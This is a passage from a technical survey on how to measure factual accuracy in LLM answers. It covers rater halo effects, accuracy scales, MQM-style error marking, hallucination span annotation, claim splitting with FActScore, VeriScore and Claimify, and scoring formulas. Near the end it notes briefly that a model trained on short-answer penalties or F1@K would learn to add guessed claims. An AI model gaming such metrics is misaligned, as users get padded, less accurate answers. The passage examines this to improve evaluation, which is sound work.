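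*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) applies the same logic to language models. It adds praise or criticism of one quality and records whether the model's estimate of an unrelated quality shifts. Hosking and colleagues tested human raters in a similar way, with hidden instructions and with mismatched answers, and the raters' accuracy judgments shifted in both cases.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives an idea of how large a sample such a test needs. The researchers took pairs of long answers from the same model and planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair, while trying to keep its style unchanged. Human raters called 18% of the pairs a tie and picked the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest, or about 63% of all judgments. They picked the answer with planted errors in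 the other 19%. The answers in each pair already differed before the errors were added, so some of those choices may reflect other differences, which a test can avoid by planting the errors in a copy of a single answer.

A second test separates the raters instead of the answers. One group rates only accuracy and another gives only overall ratings, so no one person's general impression can affect both. An organiser who has kept individual scores can approximate this without collecting new ratings by correlating one rater's accuracy score with a different rater's overall score for the same answer. The MultiPref dataset would suit this analysis. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 pairs of answers with separate choices for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes two crowdworkers and two experts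 judging each pair. But splitting the raters removes only personal halo effects. If everyone finds confident prose more believable, both groups will make the same mistake and the correlation will stay high.

The third test varies the order of the questions. Half the raters score accuracy first, and half give the overall rating first. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) states that, ideally, a model's rating of an answer on one criterion should stay the same whichever other criteria accompany it. The same standard applies to the average ratings of a group of people. If average accuracy scores depend on whether the overall question came first, raters' general impressions are influencing those scores.

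Neither order is ideal for routine work. Asking for accuracy first risks the priming that Hosking and colleagues found. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters scored correctness and the other scales before they chose an answer, so we can't tell from their choices what they would have preferred without the scales. Asking for the overall rating first protects that rating but exposes the accuracy score to the halo effect. Using different people for the two questions solves both problems, but then two people have to read every answer, and the accuracy scale loses much of its price advantage.

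### Planted errors and separate rankings

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether a separate accuracy question helps raters to penalise errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with about three minor ones, with about three major ones, with spelling mistakes, and with bad grammar. Minor errors were typically invented names or wrong numbers. Major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Each kind of answer came in versions of about 100 and 50 words, and they edited answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed the instructions.

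Raters compared the answers in pairs. The 377 crowdworkers had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice, and 20 people with master's degrees judged a sample of 200 pairs. GPT-4 also served as a rater. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that applies the same rule as reward models on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means that an answer should win about 64% of the time, if a tie counts as half a win. Some of the results follow, for answers of about 100 words unless the table says otherwise:

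| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers, overall | Experts, overall | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1200 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1158 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1120 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 993 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 794 |
| Bad grammar, no planted factual errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 1018 |

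In the overall ranking, crowdworkers placed answers with several major errors above short correct ones. GPT-4 placed answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, and ranked ungrammatical answers below even those with several major errors. When GPT-4 compared accuracy alone, it reversed both of these rankings. But bad grammar still lowered an answer's accuracy score, and GPT-4 put ungrammatical answers without planted errors below answers with one minor factual error. That looks like a halo effect, unless the grammar was bad enough to change what the sentences meant.

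Rating accuracy separately didn't help the crowdworkers detect errors. On accuracy alone, they gave short correct answers 963 points, almost the same as the 955 they gave short answers with several major errors. The experts' accuracy ranking closely resembled their overall ranking, so they had apparently put accuracy first in their overall ratings too.

The comparison between people and GPT-4 isn't quite fair, because human raters saw the questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language on one screen, while GPT-4 answered each in a separate prompt. When Wu and Aji put all three questions in one prompt, GPT-4 again rated answers with one minor error above short correct ones on accuracy (1221 against 1146). But it still rated short correct answers above those with several minor errors, which it had not done when asked for an overall rating. Most of its improvement on that comparison therefore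 came from being asked about accuracy at all. The shared screen may have made the crowdworkers' accuracy ratings worse, but they more likely failed because they weren't checking the facts.

### Model-rated scales and recent datasets

*UltraFeedback* (2023) uses GPT-4 instead of human raters for the whole dataset, scoring answers from 17 models between 1 and 5 for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. The published template for instruction-following presents four answers at once and covers only that quality, much like Wu and Aji's separate prompts. But the definition of truthfulness mixes accuracy with faithfulness, because it covers agreement with both facts and any text the user supplied. The definition of helpfulness also includes "accurate" information, so some correlation between the helpfulness and truthfulness scores is built in.

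Model-generated ratings cost far less than human ones, but someone has to check them. Wang and colleagues declined to use GPT-4's ratings for HelpSteer partly because its biases as a rater were poorly understood and people often hadn't validated its scores. Users of the data must also decide what counts as a pass. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) accepts a 4 for helpfulness but requires a 5 for both honesty and truthfulness. A strict cutoff makes sense for truth because any score below 5 suggests that the rater found something wrong.

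Newer datasets haven't settled on accuracy scales. *IndoPref* (2025), a collection of Indonesian answers, combines scores for qualities such as relevance and fluency with a choice of the best answer. Nvidia went back to one overall judgment. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters to judge how much better one answer was than the other in more than 40,000 pairs, and to explain why in 10 to 50 words. They encouraged raters to check claims on the web. Raters can identify the exact error in a written reason, which they can't do with a number. But if the reason doesn't mention accuracy, nobody can tell whether the rater found the facts correct or didn't check them.

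### Where a single number is enough

An accuracy scale works best on short answers about subjects the raters know. If an answer makes only three or four claims, a rater can check them all, and a low score leaves few claims where the error could be. The HelpSteer2 organisers likewise removed prompts that needed programming skills or another language, because their raters couldn't judge the answers.

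The scale works less well for long answers, even if raters check every claim. If each claim is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with 4 claims has an 81% chance of being free of errors. The chance falls to 60% for 10 claims and 13% for 40. On Nvidia's scale any false statement limits the score to 2, so most long answers would score 2 or below, and an answer with one wrong detail would get the same score as an answer with five.

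Whole-number scores are coarse for short answers too. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. An accuracy scale will have similar ties. They matter little when an organiser averages thousands of scores to compare two models, but a lot when the organiser has to choose between two answers.

A developer also can't tell from a number what to fix. If two raters give a 40-claim answer a 2, they may have found the same error or two different ones, and a third rater who gives it a 4 may have missed both. HelpSteer2's form has a box for "Contains incorrect information", but a tick in that box doesn't show which sentence is incorrect.

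## Marking errors where they occur in the text

Raters highlight each error in the text and choose its type and severity from a list. The organiser assigns points to each kind of error and adds up the total, so raters don't choose a score. Unlike a number on an accuracy scale, the marks show where each error is. The Fine-Grained RLHF method uses such marks in training.

### How translators score a text by its errors

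The best-tested version of this procedure comes from machine translation. Between 2012 and 2018, two EU projects developed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a list of error types with a method for scoring them. Organisers choose the types and weights that suit their purpose. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google adapted MQM for general translation.

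The raters saw each translation next to its source text, divided into segments of one or more sentences. They highlighted up to five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there were more. The main categories were accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions, such as date formats. In MQM, accuracy means faithfulness to the source text rather than factual correctness.

Each error also got a severity, which determined its points:

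| Kind of error | Description | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Major | May mislead the reader, because the meaning changes or the error is in a prominent place | 5 |
| Minor | Noticeable, but no meaning is lost | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | Affects only the look of the text | 0.1 |
| Neutral | A matter of the rater's taste | 0 |
| Non-translation | The segment is too garbled to separate the errors | 25 |

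Suppose a program translates the German sentence "Ägypten verstaatlichte den Suezkanal 1956" as "Egypt privatised the Suez canal, in 1956". One rater marks "privatised" as a major error, the small "c" in "canal" as a minor one and the comma as minor punctuation, for a total of 6.1 points. A second rater marks only "privatised" (5 points), and a third marks "privatised" and the comma (5.1). The segment's score is the average, and lower is better:

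$$\frac{6.1 + 5 + 5.1}{3} = 5.4$$

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems. This statistical reason doesn't show that readers find a mistranslated verb five times as bad as a clumsy phrase.

### Why the ranking of translation systems changed

The researchers applied this scheme to 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. The texts came from WMT 2020, an annual machine translation competition. For each language pair they compared ten translations, two or three by people and the rest by machines. Six professional translators per language pair marked the errors, with three marking each segment.

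The competition had already ranked most of these translations by overall scores from 0 to 100. Crowdworkers scored the Chinese-to-English translations by comparing each with a human translation, and a mix of researchers and translators scored the English-to-German ones.

Freitag and colleagues used the professionals' marks to produce a ranking very different from the competition's. One human translation from Chinese rose from last of nine in the competition to second of ten. A German version in which linguists had deliberately reworded an existing translation rose from tenth to third. In both languages, every human translation ranked above every machine translation.

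Two more sets of ratings help to separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the method. Crowdworkers and a second group of professionals scored the same segments from 0 to 6 without marking anything. Since both groups used the same scale, a difference between them points to the raters. A difference between the two groups of professionals points to the method, apart from chance differences between the people. The published rankings show how many pairs of translations each set of scores put in the opposite order to the error marks:

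| Overall scores | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, 0 to 100 | 16 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | 4 of 45 pairs | 18 of 45 pairs |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 1 of 45 pairs | 0 of 45 pairs, with one tie |

Professionals who only chose a number produced almost the same ranking as professionals who marked errors, so most of the change seems to come from the raters and not from the marking. Some of the crowdworkers' disagreement was probably noise, since only one crowdworker rated each segment, compared with three professionals. The competition's scores also covered only some of the documents for each system. No crowdworkers marked errors, so the study can't show whether marking would have improved their ratings.

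The method made more difference to single segments, on which the two groups of professionals had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Freitag and colleagues also argue that marking errors separates similar systems better. Their example is two Chinese-to-English systems that were only 0.04 points apart on the 0-to-6 scale. The two methods use different units, so their gaps can't be compared directly. As a share of the distance between the best and worst translation, the gap was 9% on the scale and 12% in error points, which is a small improvement.

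A clearer advantage is that the organiser can calculate a separate accuracy score from the same marks. In this study, a score based on accuracy errors alone gave nearly the same ranking as the full score.

Marks still depend on how strict a rater is. For Chinese to English, the strictest professional rater gave 26% more penalty points than average, and the most lenient gave 29% fewer. Each rater judged all ten translations of the same documents, so these differences did not favour any one system. The researchers estimate that a reliable ranking needs about 950 segment ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. The same number of ratings gives a more reliable ranking if raters judge a few sentences from each of many documents.

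### Error types for facts

Chatbot answers often have no source text, so a rater has to compare them with the world. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, defined six error types for this purpose. They used the types to train and test FAVA, a program that marks errors automatically. Here they are with invented examples about the Suez Canal:

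| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | One name, date or similar detail | "Egypt nationalised the canal in 1952." |
| Relation | A verb, preposition or adjective | "The canal separates the Mediterranean from the Red Sea." |
| Sentence | The whole statement | "Egypt never nationalised the canal." |
| Invented | Something that doesn't exist | "Ships enter through the Lesseps Lock." |
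| Subjective | An opinion without general validity | "It is the finest canal in the world." |
| Unverifiable | A factual claim that no source confirms or contradicts | "Nasser rehearsed his announcement in front of a mirror." |

Twenty students trained for 45 minutes and then marked errors in answers from three 2023 models. Two students marked each answer. This took each student about ten minutes, for which the researchers paid $3.50. Wrong entities made up 48% of the errors.

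The last two types, which include statements that nobody has shown to be false, made up about a fifth of the marks in ChatGPT's answers. Mishra and colleagues report that 59.8% of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one hallucination, but that isn't the share with a false statement. An organiser who wants to measure factual accuracy should leave out opinions and count unverifiable claims separately.

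The students agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on its exact type. Mishra and colleagues mention a statistic that corrects for chance agreement but report percentages, so it isn't clear whether these figures include the correction. Programs are also worse at identifying the type. In *FRED* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 89.7 out of 100 on the same data for detecting errors of any kind but 67.2 for entity errors. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of marks that are correct. Organisers who don't need six types would probably get more reliable labels from two or three.

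The FAVA types have no severities, and MQM's severity definitions don't fit factual errors well, because a minor error in MQM is one that doesn't mislead the reader, and almost any wrong fact could. Even professional translators differed in how often they called an accuracy error major, with 24% for translations into German and 69% for translations from Chinese. The difficulty of Chinese may explain some of that difference, but the two groups may also have used different thresholds for "major".

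An organiser could give 5 points to each wrong main claim and 1 to each wrong minor claim. Answer A about the Suez Canal would then get 6 points, 5 for the wrong year and 1 for the wrong length. An answer with six wrong minor details would also get 6, which may not match what users care about. If the ranking of models changes when the weight of 5 becomes 2 or 10, the organiser should report that.

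### Where an error begins and ends

Raters who find the same error often highlight different words. In answer A, one rater might mark "1952" and another "Egypt nationalised it in 1952". Their marks share one word out of five, an overlap of 20%, although they agree about which fact is wrong.

Raters had this problem in Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition for programs that highlight errors in language models' answers in 14 languages. The organisers wrote questions about Wikipedia pages and picked fluent answers that seemed to contain errors. For the Chinese part, up to six raters marked the errors in each answer and could consult Wikipedia.

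*Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 of the Chinese answers. An average of 195 tokens per answer counted as wrong when half the raters had to agree, and 30 when all of them had to. In one answer, the marks covered two of the three characters in the word for "producer", even though the man described was a producer. Some raters marked percent signs and brackets in nonsensical passages, while others did not.

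Liu and colleagues measured agreement as the chance that two raters of the same answer give a token the same label. The average was 0.462, lower than the 0.5 that raters would reach by tossing a coin for every token. That can happen if some raters highlight nearly the whole answer and others only a few words. The calculation may also be wrong, because it depends on the exact number of raters for each answer.

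The researchers then had 40 people, four per answer, correct the same answers instead of highlighting errors. They counted every deleted token as an error. Per answer, 269 tokens were deleted by at least two of the four people, and 157 by all four. Agreement rose to 0.756, and each answer took about four minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that rewriting keeps raters more focused. This is plausible because raters see at once whether the corrected sentence works.

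But the rewriters had Google or GPT-4o, while the original raters had Wikipedia, and four people are more likely to agree unanimously than six. More deleted text also doesn't necessarily mean more errors found. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that the film had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A rewriter corrected the title and deleted the sentence about the prize, which was true of *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* but not of the film that replaced it.

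Organisers can reduce such differences with rules. The first two below follow from the FAVA error types and the next two from Freitag and colleagues' instructions, while the last is an untested suggestion for cases like the Sandberg answer:

- Mark the fewest words that the rater could replace to make the statement true.
- If no small change is enough, mark the whole statement.
- Give two separate errors two separate marks.
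- If several errors affect the same words, mark only the most severe.
- If a later sentence depends on an earlier error, mark it only if it is also false by itself.

In Freitag and colleagues' scheme, the length of a mark doesn't affect the score, but splitting one error into two marks doubles its points. When organisers measure agreement, they should first count how often raters marked the same error and only then compare the exact words. Mishra and colleagues avoided having to decide where an error starts and ends by testing whether programs could detect a given type of error in each sentence. For Mu-SHROOM, *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) lists better handling of disagreement and severity as future work.

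### Judging every clause, or only some

An organiser can also divide the text in advance and ask raters to judge each piece. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) split long summaries at punctuation and conjunctions, mostly into clauses. Three raters judged whether the source text supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. The researchers compared these scores with those that raters had given to each of the same 120 summaries as a whole. Both sets of scores measured faithfulness to a story or a biomedical article, not factual accuracy.

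Judging clauses brought raters' scores closer together. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories, and averaged over three sets of summaries, it fell from 14.0 to 7.8. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

Some of this drop occurs because averaging many yes-or-no judgments partly cancels out random mistakes. Two raters who each reject 10 of 40 clauses both give a score of 75%, even if they reject completely different clauses. The smaller spread makes a system's average score more reliable, but the raters may still disagree about where the errors are. For the stories, the drop may also partly reflect a difference in raters, because the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study.

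Judging every clause is slow. In one test, raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause. Krishna and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if each rater judged only a random half of each summary. The resulting ranking of summaries had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the ranking from the full ratings, but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. For the biomedical summaries, when raters judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, clause-based scores varied more between raters than whole-summary scores did.

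Rating a sample works for comparing systems but not for approving single answers. If an answer contains one error, a rater who checks half of the answer has a 50% chance of not seeing it. If three raters each draw their own half, the chance that none of them sees it is still 12.5%. Krishna and colleagues make a similar point about summaries with very few errors, though the summaries in their study had many.

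### Unmarked text and missing information

Clause judgments also avoid the ambiguity of unmarked text in free highlighting. If a rater marks only "1952" in answer A, the organiser can't tell whether the rater checked the canal's length and missed the error or never checked it. Counting all unmarked text as correct inflates the score, as a scale without a "cannot tell" option does, and the least careful raters distort the result most. To reduce this problem, raters can use a second colour for statements they have checked and found correct, and a third for those they couldn't verify. This takes longer and is close to judging an answer claim by claim.

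A limit on the number of marks has a similar effect. Five marks are enough for a sentence, but a rater limited to five on a page-long answer may have to leave known errors unmarked.

Missing information is harder to record, because the answer contains no words to highlight. When rating translations with MQM, raters can mark the missing passage in the source text. A chatbot's answer to an ordinary question has no source text, so the organiser has to add a separate box for omissions or list the necessary facts before rating starts. As with an accuracy scale, omissions should usually stay out of the accuracy score. The difficult cases are answers that mislead by omission, such as a description of a medicine that lists its benefits but not its main danger. Raters will handle these inconsistently unless the organiser tells them whether to count them as errors.

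## Splitting an answer into claims and scoring them

When raters highlight errors, the text they leave unmarked may be correct or unchecked. Claim-by-claim rating removes this doubt, because raters have to give a verdict on every claim. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed the method that later researchers have adapted or criticized.

FActScore tested InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, by asking each for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT split each sentence into short claims, and human raters corrected the result. Other raters, who had listed fact-checking as a skill, looked up each claim in the English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's score is its factual precision, and a system's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. PerplexityAI got 71.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and InstructGPT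 42.5%. These systems date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores don't describe current models.

Whole sentences would have been too coarse to score, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. But checking every claim takes time. The average biography contained 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and cost about $4 to rate, or 10 to 15 cents per claim.

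Two raters labelled the same claims for a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of them. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable claims. For example, the actor Chadwick Boseman produced one music video, and raters differed on whether that makes him a producer.

### How finely to split

Raters split InstructGPT's claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the program more often split too finely than too coarsely. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no natural end. The statement that California and New York banned plastic bags contains one claim about each state, but a splitter could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

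Over-splitting changes the score even though the answer stays the same. Answer A about the Suez Canal wrongly claims that "Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1952". A program could split this into "Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal", which is true, and "The nationalisation took place in 1952", which is false. Answer A would then have 9 correct claims out of 11, and its precision would rise from 80% to 82%.

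Over-splitting can also make one mistake count several times. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence split into four claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. If the building weren't a museum, that one error would make three of the four claims wrong.

Some statements lose their meaning when split. Song and colleagues mention the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. The claim is about what the impeachment led to, so checking that Johnson was impeached doesn't test it. A sensible but untested rule is to split a sentence only where one part could be wrong while the other is right, and both are worth checking.

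### Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

A rater can't check "It is about 250 kilometres long" without knowing that "it" means the Suez Canal, so the splitter has to put the name in the claim. FActScore's splitter sometimes left pronouns in, as in "His notable film credits include The Game". VeriScore, a method from Song and colleagues, gives the splitter each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that the splitter can fill in such references.

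Even a claim with no pronouns may lack context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a rater who finds that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare might mark the claim wrong.

Adding too much context can make a true claim false. In answer A, "Nasser announced the takeover" is true. If the program rewrites it as "Nasser announced the nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1952", the wrong year makes a second claim false and precision falls to 70%. The rewritten claim should identify the person or event without repeating other details that the rater is already checking.

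Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, uses a language model to process each sentence in three stages. The model first removes anything that nobody could check. It then looks for ambiguity and checks whether readers would agree on one interpretation, given the rest of the answer. Finally, it splits the sentence into claims and puts any context it adds in brackets, so a rater can see what came from the answer and what the model inferred. If the model can't resolve an ambiguity, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear claims in it. That is a poor choice for an accuracy rating because raters would miss errors in the discarded sentence. An organiser could send such sentences to a human rater instead.

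The researchers compared Claimify with VeriScore and two other methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. One was SAFE, the automatic checking system that Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. SAFE splits sentences with an extended version of FActScore's instructions. The other, DnD, splits and rewrites sentences in one step.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out |
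|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

If a claim doesn't follow from the answer, the rater is checking something the model never wrote. SAFE extracted almost 60 claims per answer, and about two of them (3.4%) didn't follow from it. For DnD the number is about eight. GPT-4o judged whether each claim followed. The researchers labelled 80 claims themselves and disagreed with GPT-4o on five, so its judgments are accurate enough to distinguish DnD's rate from Claimify's, but not Claimify's from VeriScore's.

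Missing context remains a problem for all four methods. To measure it, Metropolitansky and Larson had a program write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched the web for each version, and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. Claimify had the lowest rate, but only by about one percentage point. Some verdicts probably differed only because differently worded searches can return different pages.

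### Dropping what nobody can check

Biographies consist mostly of facts, but a typical chatbot answer also contains advice, opinions and comparisons. One answer in Song and colleagues' study compared the pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. If a splitter turns that comparison into a claim, no source will support it and the answer will lose points for a harmless figure of speech.

VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as a time or place. The number of claims depends on the kind of text. Song and colleagues counted 0.03 claims per sentence in GPT-4's short stories and 2.31 in its continuations of non-fiction books. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, builds on VeriScore because VeriScore works for more kinds of text than earlier methods.

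Three people compared the lists of claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. However, the researchers had told them to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for. To save time and money, the researchers also left out SAFE's final step, which removes irrelevant claims.

The table above shows that VeriScore is strict enough to leave out nearly all uncheckable details, but it also misses 44% of the checkable ones, and raters can't catch errors in claims they never see. SAFE and DnD cover more but keep most of the uncheckable material, which wastes raters' time. Claimify has the best balance in this test, though its inventors designed the test and ran it on a single collection of answers.

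People also find it hard to decide what is checkable. When three people marked which of Copilot's sentences contained a factual claim, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.44 at first and 0.72 after practice and discussion. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026), raters struggled to agree on which scientific claims needed checking. An organiser should use a trial batch to settle the rules for this step before paying anyone to look up facts.

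### Claims that the evidence cannot settle

Raters can usually label each remaining claim as supported, refuted, or undecidable from the evidence they have. FActScore combines the last two as "not supported", so a claim with that label may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that 13 each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. Most of the others were opinions or details that Wikipedia didn't mention, and three were rating mistakes. In a separate sample of 30 unsupported claims by ChatGPT about little-known people, three had support elsewhere on the web.

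Undecidable claims are common outside biographies too. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with web search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. If undecided claims count as errors, as in VeriScore, precision is 55%. If the organiser leaves them out, it is 95%. Neither figure is the true one, but the labels do give limits. With *S* supported, *R* refuted and *U* undecidable claims, the share of true claims lies between

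$$\frac{S}{S+R+U} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{S+U}{S+R+U}$$

as long as the other labels are right. Here the limits are 55% and 97%. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional raters check claims from answers to Japanese questions about misleading social media posts. Their final labels were 929 supported, 250 refuted and 559 undecidable, which gives limits of 53% and 86%. The raters also judged a further 175 claims impossible to evaluate, although the splitting program had instructions to make every claim verifiable.

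Leaving out undecidable claims favours models that make obscure ones. If answer A added that Nasser rehearsed his announcement in front of a mirror, the raters would find no evidence for or against it, and the answer's precision would stay at 80%. Counting the claim as an error would lower precision to 73%, but the same rule would penalise a true detail from a book that isn't online. It is safest to report the three shares separately and use a combined score only when the undecidable share is small or similar for all the models being compared.

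When raters of the same claim disagree, a majority vote handles the label "not enough information" badly, because two raters who found nothing would outvote one who found a page refuting the claim. Niwa and colleagues instead let a verdict with evidence override that label, and used a majority vote only when some raters found support and others found a contradiction. This avoids the problem in HelpSteer2's filtering, which could discard the score of the only person who had looked up a date.

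FActScore's "irrelevant" label also needs a rule. It covers claims unrelated to the request and claims that depend on an earlier error, such as a description of a television show in which the person never appeared. Judging by the published percentages, irrelevant claims count against the score. Excluding them would raise ChatGPT's precision from 58% to about 65% and PerplexityAI's from 72% to about 85%, widening PerplexityAI's lead.

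### From labels to a score

With *N* checked claims, of which *S* are supported, factual precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{N}$$

As before, this is 8/10 or 0.80 for answer A and 6/6 or 1.00 for answer B. Precision ignores how much an answer says, so a model can raise it by writing one safe sentence. The FActScore software therefore includes an optional penalty for answers with fewer than γ claims:

$$\text{score} = P \times e^{\,1-\gamma/N} \quad \text{if } N < \gamma$$

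Abu Ahmad and colleagues set γ at 10. Answer A has exactly 10 claims and keeps its 0.80, while B falls to 0.51.

Wei and colleagues proposed a different correction called F1@K, which *HalluLens* describes as a combination of precision and recall. Recall normally means the share of all relevant facts that an answer includes. Nobody can list every relevant fact about an open question, so F1@K treats *K* supported claims as enough:

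$$R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. It is 0 if no claim is supported. At *K* = 8, answer A has full recall and an F1 of 0.89, while answer B has a recall of 6/8 and an F1 of 0.86.

All these formulas treat a wrong length as seriously as a wrong year. An organiser who disagrees can give each claim a weight *w* for its importance to the question and calculate

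$$P_w = \frac{\text{total weight of the supported claims}}{\text{total weight of all checked claims}}$$

If the two main claims in each answer have a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, answer A scores 10/14, or 0.71, and B scores 1.00.

| Formula | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Precision with a penalty below 10 claims | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| F1 at *K* = 8 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
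| Precision with main claims weighted 3 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Each answer wins under two of the four formulas, although the raters' labels are the same throughout. The length corrections favor the less accurate answer here. A user who wanted two dates gets both from B and only one from A, yet A wins under these corrections because it includes more about locks and Port Said.

The result for F1 also depends on *K*. Answer B has the higher F1 when *K* is 7 or less, and A does when *K* is 8 or more. Song and colleagues set *K* at the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers in a subject area, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Either way, *K* depends on which models are in the test, so adding a few wordy models could move A ahead of B without a change to either answer. In Wei and colleagues' results, as *HalluLens* reports them,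 GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1 at both values of *K*, with 95.0 at *K* = 64 and 66.4 at *K* = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1 of only 73.5 at *K* = 64.

The short-answer penalty can favour false statements. If B added four invented claims, its precision would drop to 0.60, but the penalty would no longer apply because B would have 10 claims, and its score would rise from 0.51 to 0.60. F1 has a milder form of this problem. While an answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, adding a claim raises its expected score if the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For B at *K* = 8, a 43% chance is enough. Both formulas may be acceptable for comparing models that weren't trained on them, but a model trained to raise either score would learn to guess.

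Scores from different formulas and evidence sources aren't interchangeable. Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored the same scientific paragraphs with VeriScore and with *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, and found a correlation of only 0.22. The two methods used different formulas, and one took its evidence from web searches while the other used survey papers. The researchers think the difference in evidence is the more likely cause of the low correlation.

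With importance weights, B no longer loses to a longer but less accurate answer. If main claims have a weight of 3, both answers have supported claims worth 10 points. If *K* is also measured in points, the two answers have the same recall at any *K*, and B wins because its precision is higher. The weight of 3 is arbitrary, and someone has to decide which claims are main ones, as the raters in Niwa and colleagues' study did. Organisers should choose the weights before they see the results and check whether the ranking stays the same with other reasonable values.

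### Wrong claims and wrong answers

A low rate of wrong claims can hide a high rate of wrong answers. If a share *e* of claims is wrong and errors are independent, the share of *n*-claim answers with at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If 1% of claims are wrong, errors are independent, and each answer contains 20 claims, about 18% of answers will contain at least one wrong claim. To lower that to 1%, the model would have to get no more than about 0.05% of its claims wrong.

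Errors are rarely independent. Min and colleagues found more of them towards the ends of biographies and in biographies of little-known people. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became less well known. For a given error rate, fewer answers contain an error when errors cluster. If 1% of claims are wrong and each answer has 20 claims, the share of answers with an error could be anywhere from 1%, if a few answers are wrong throughout, to 20%, if no answer has more than one error. The organiser can count these answers from the same labels, and should report both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with an error. For a model that gives medical advice, the share of answers with a serious error is probably more useful than the share of wrong claims.

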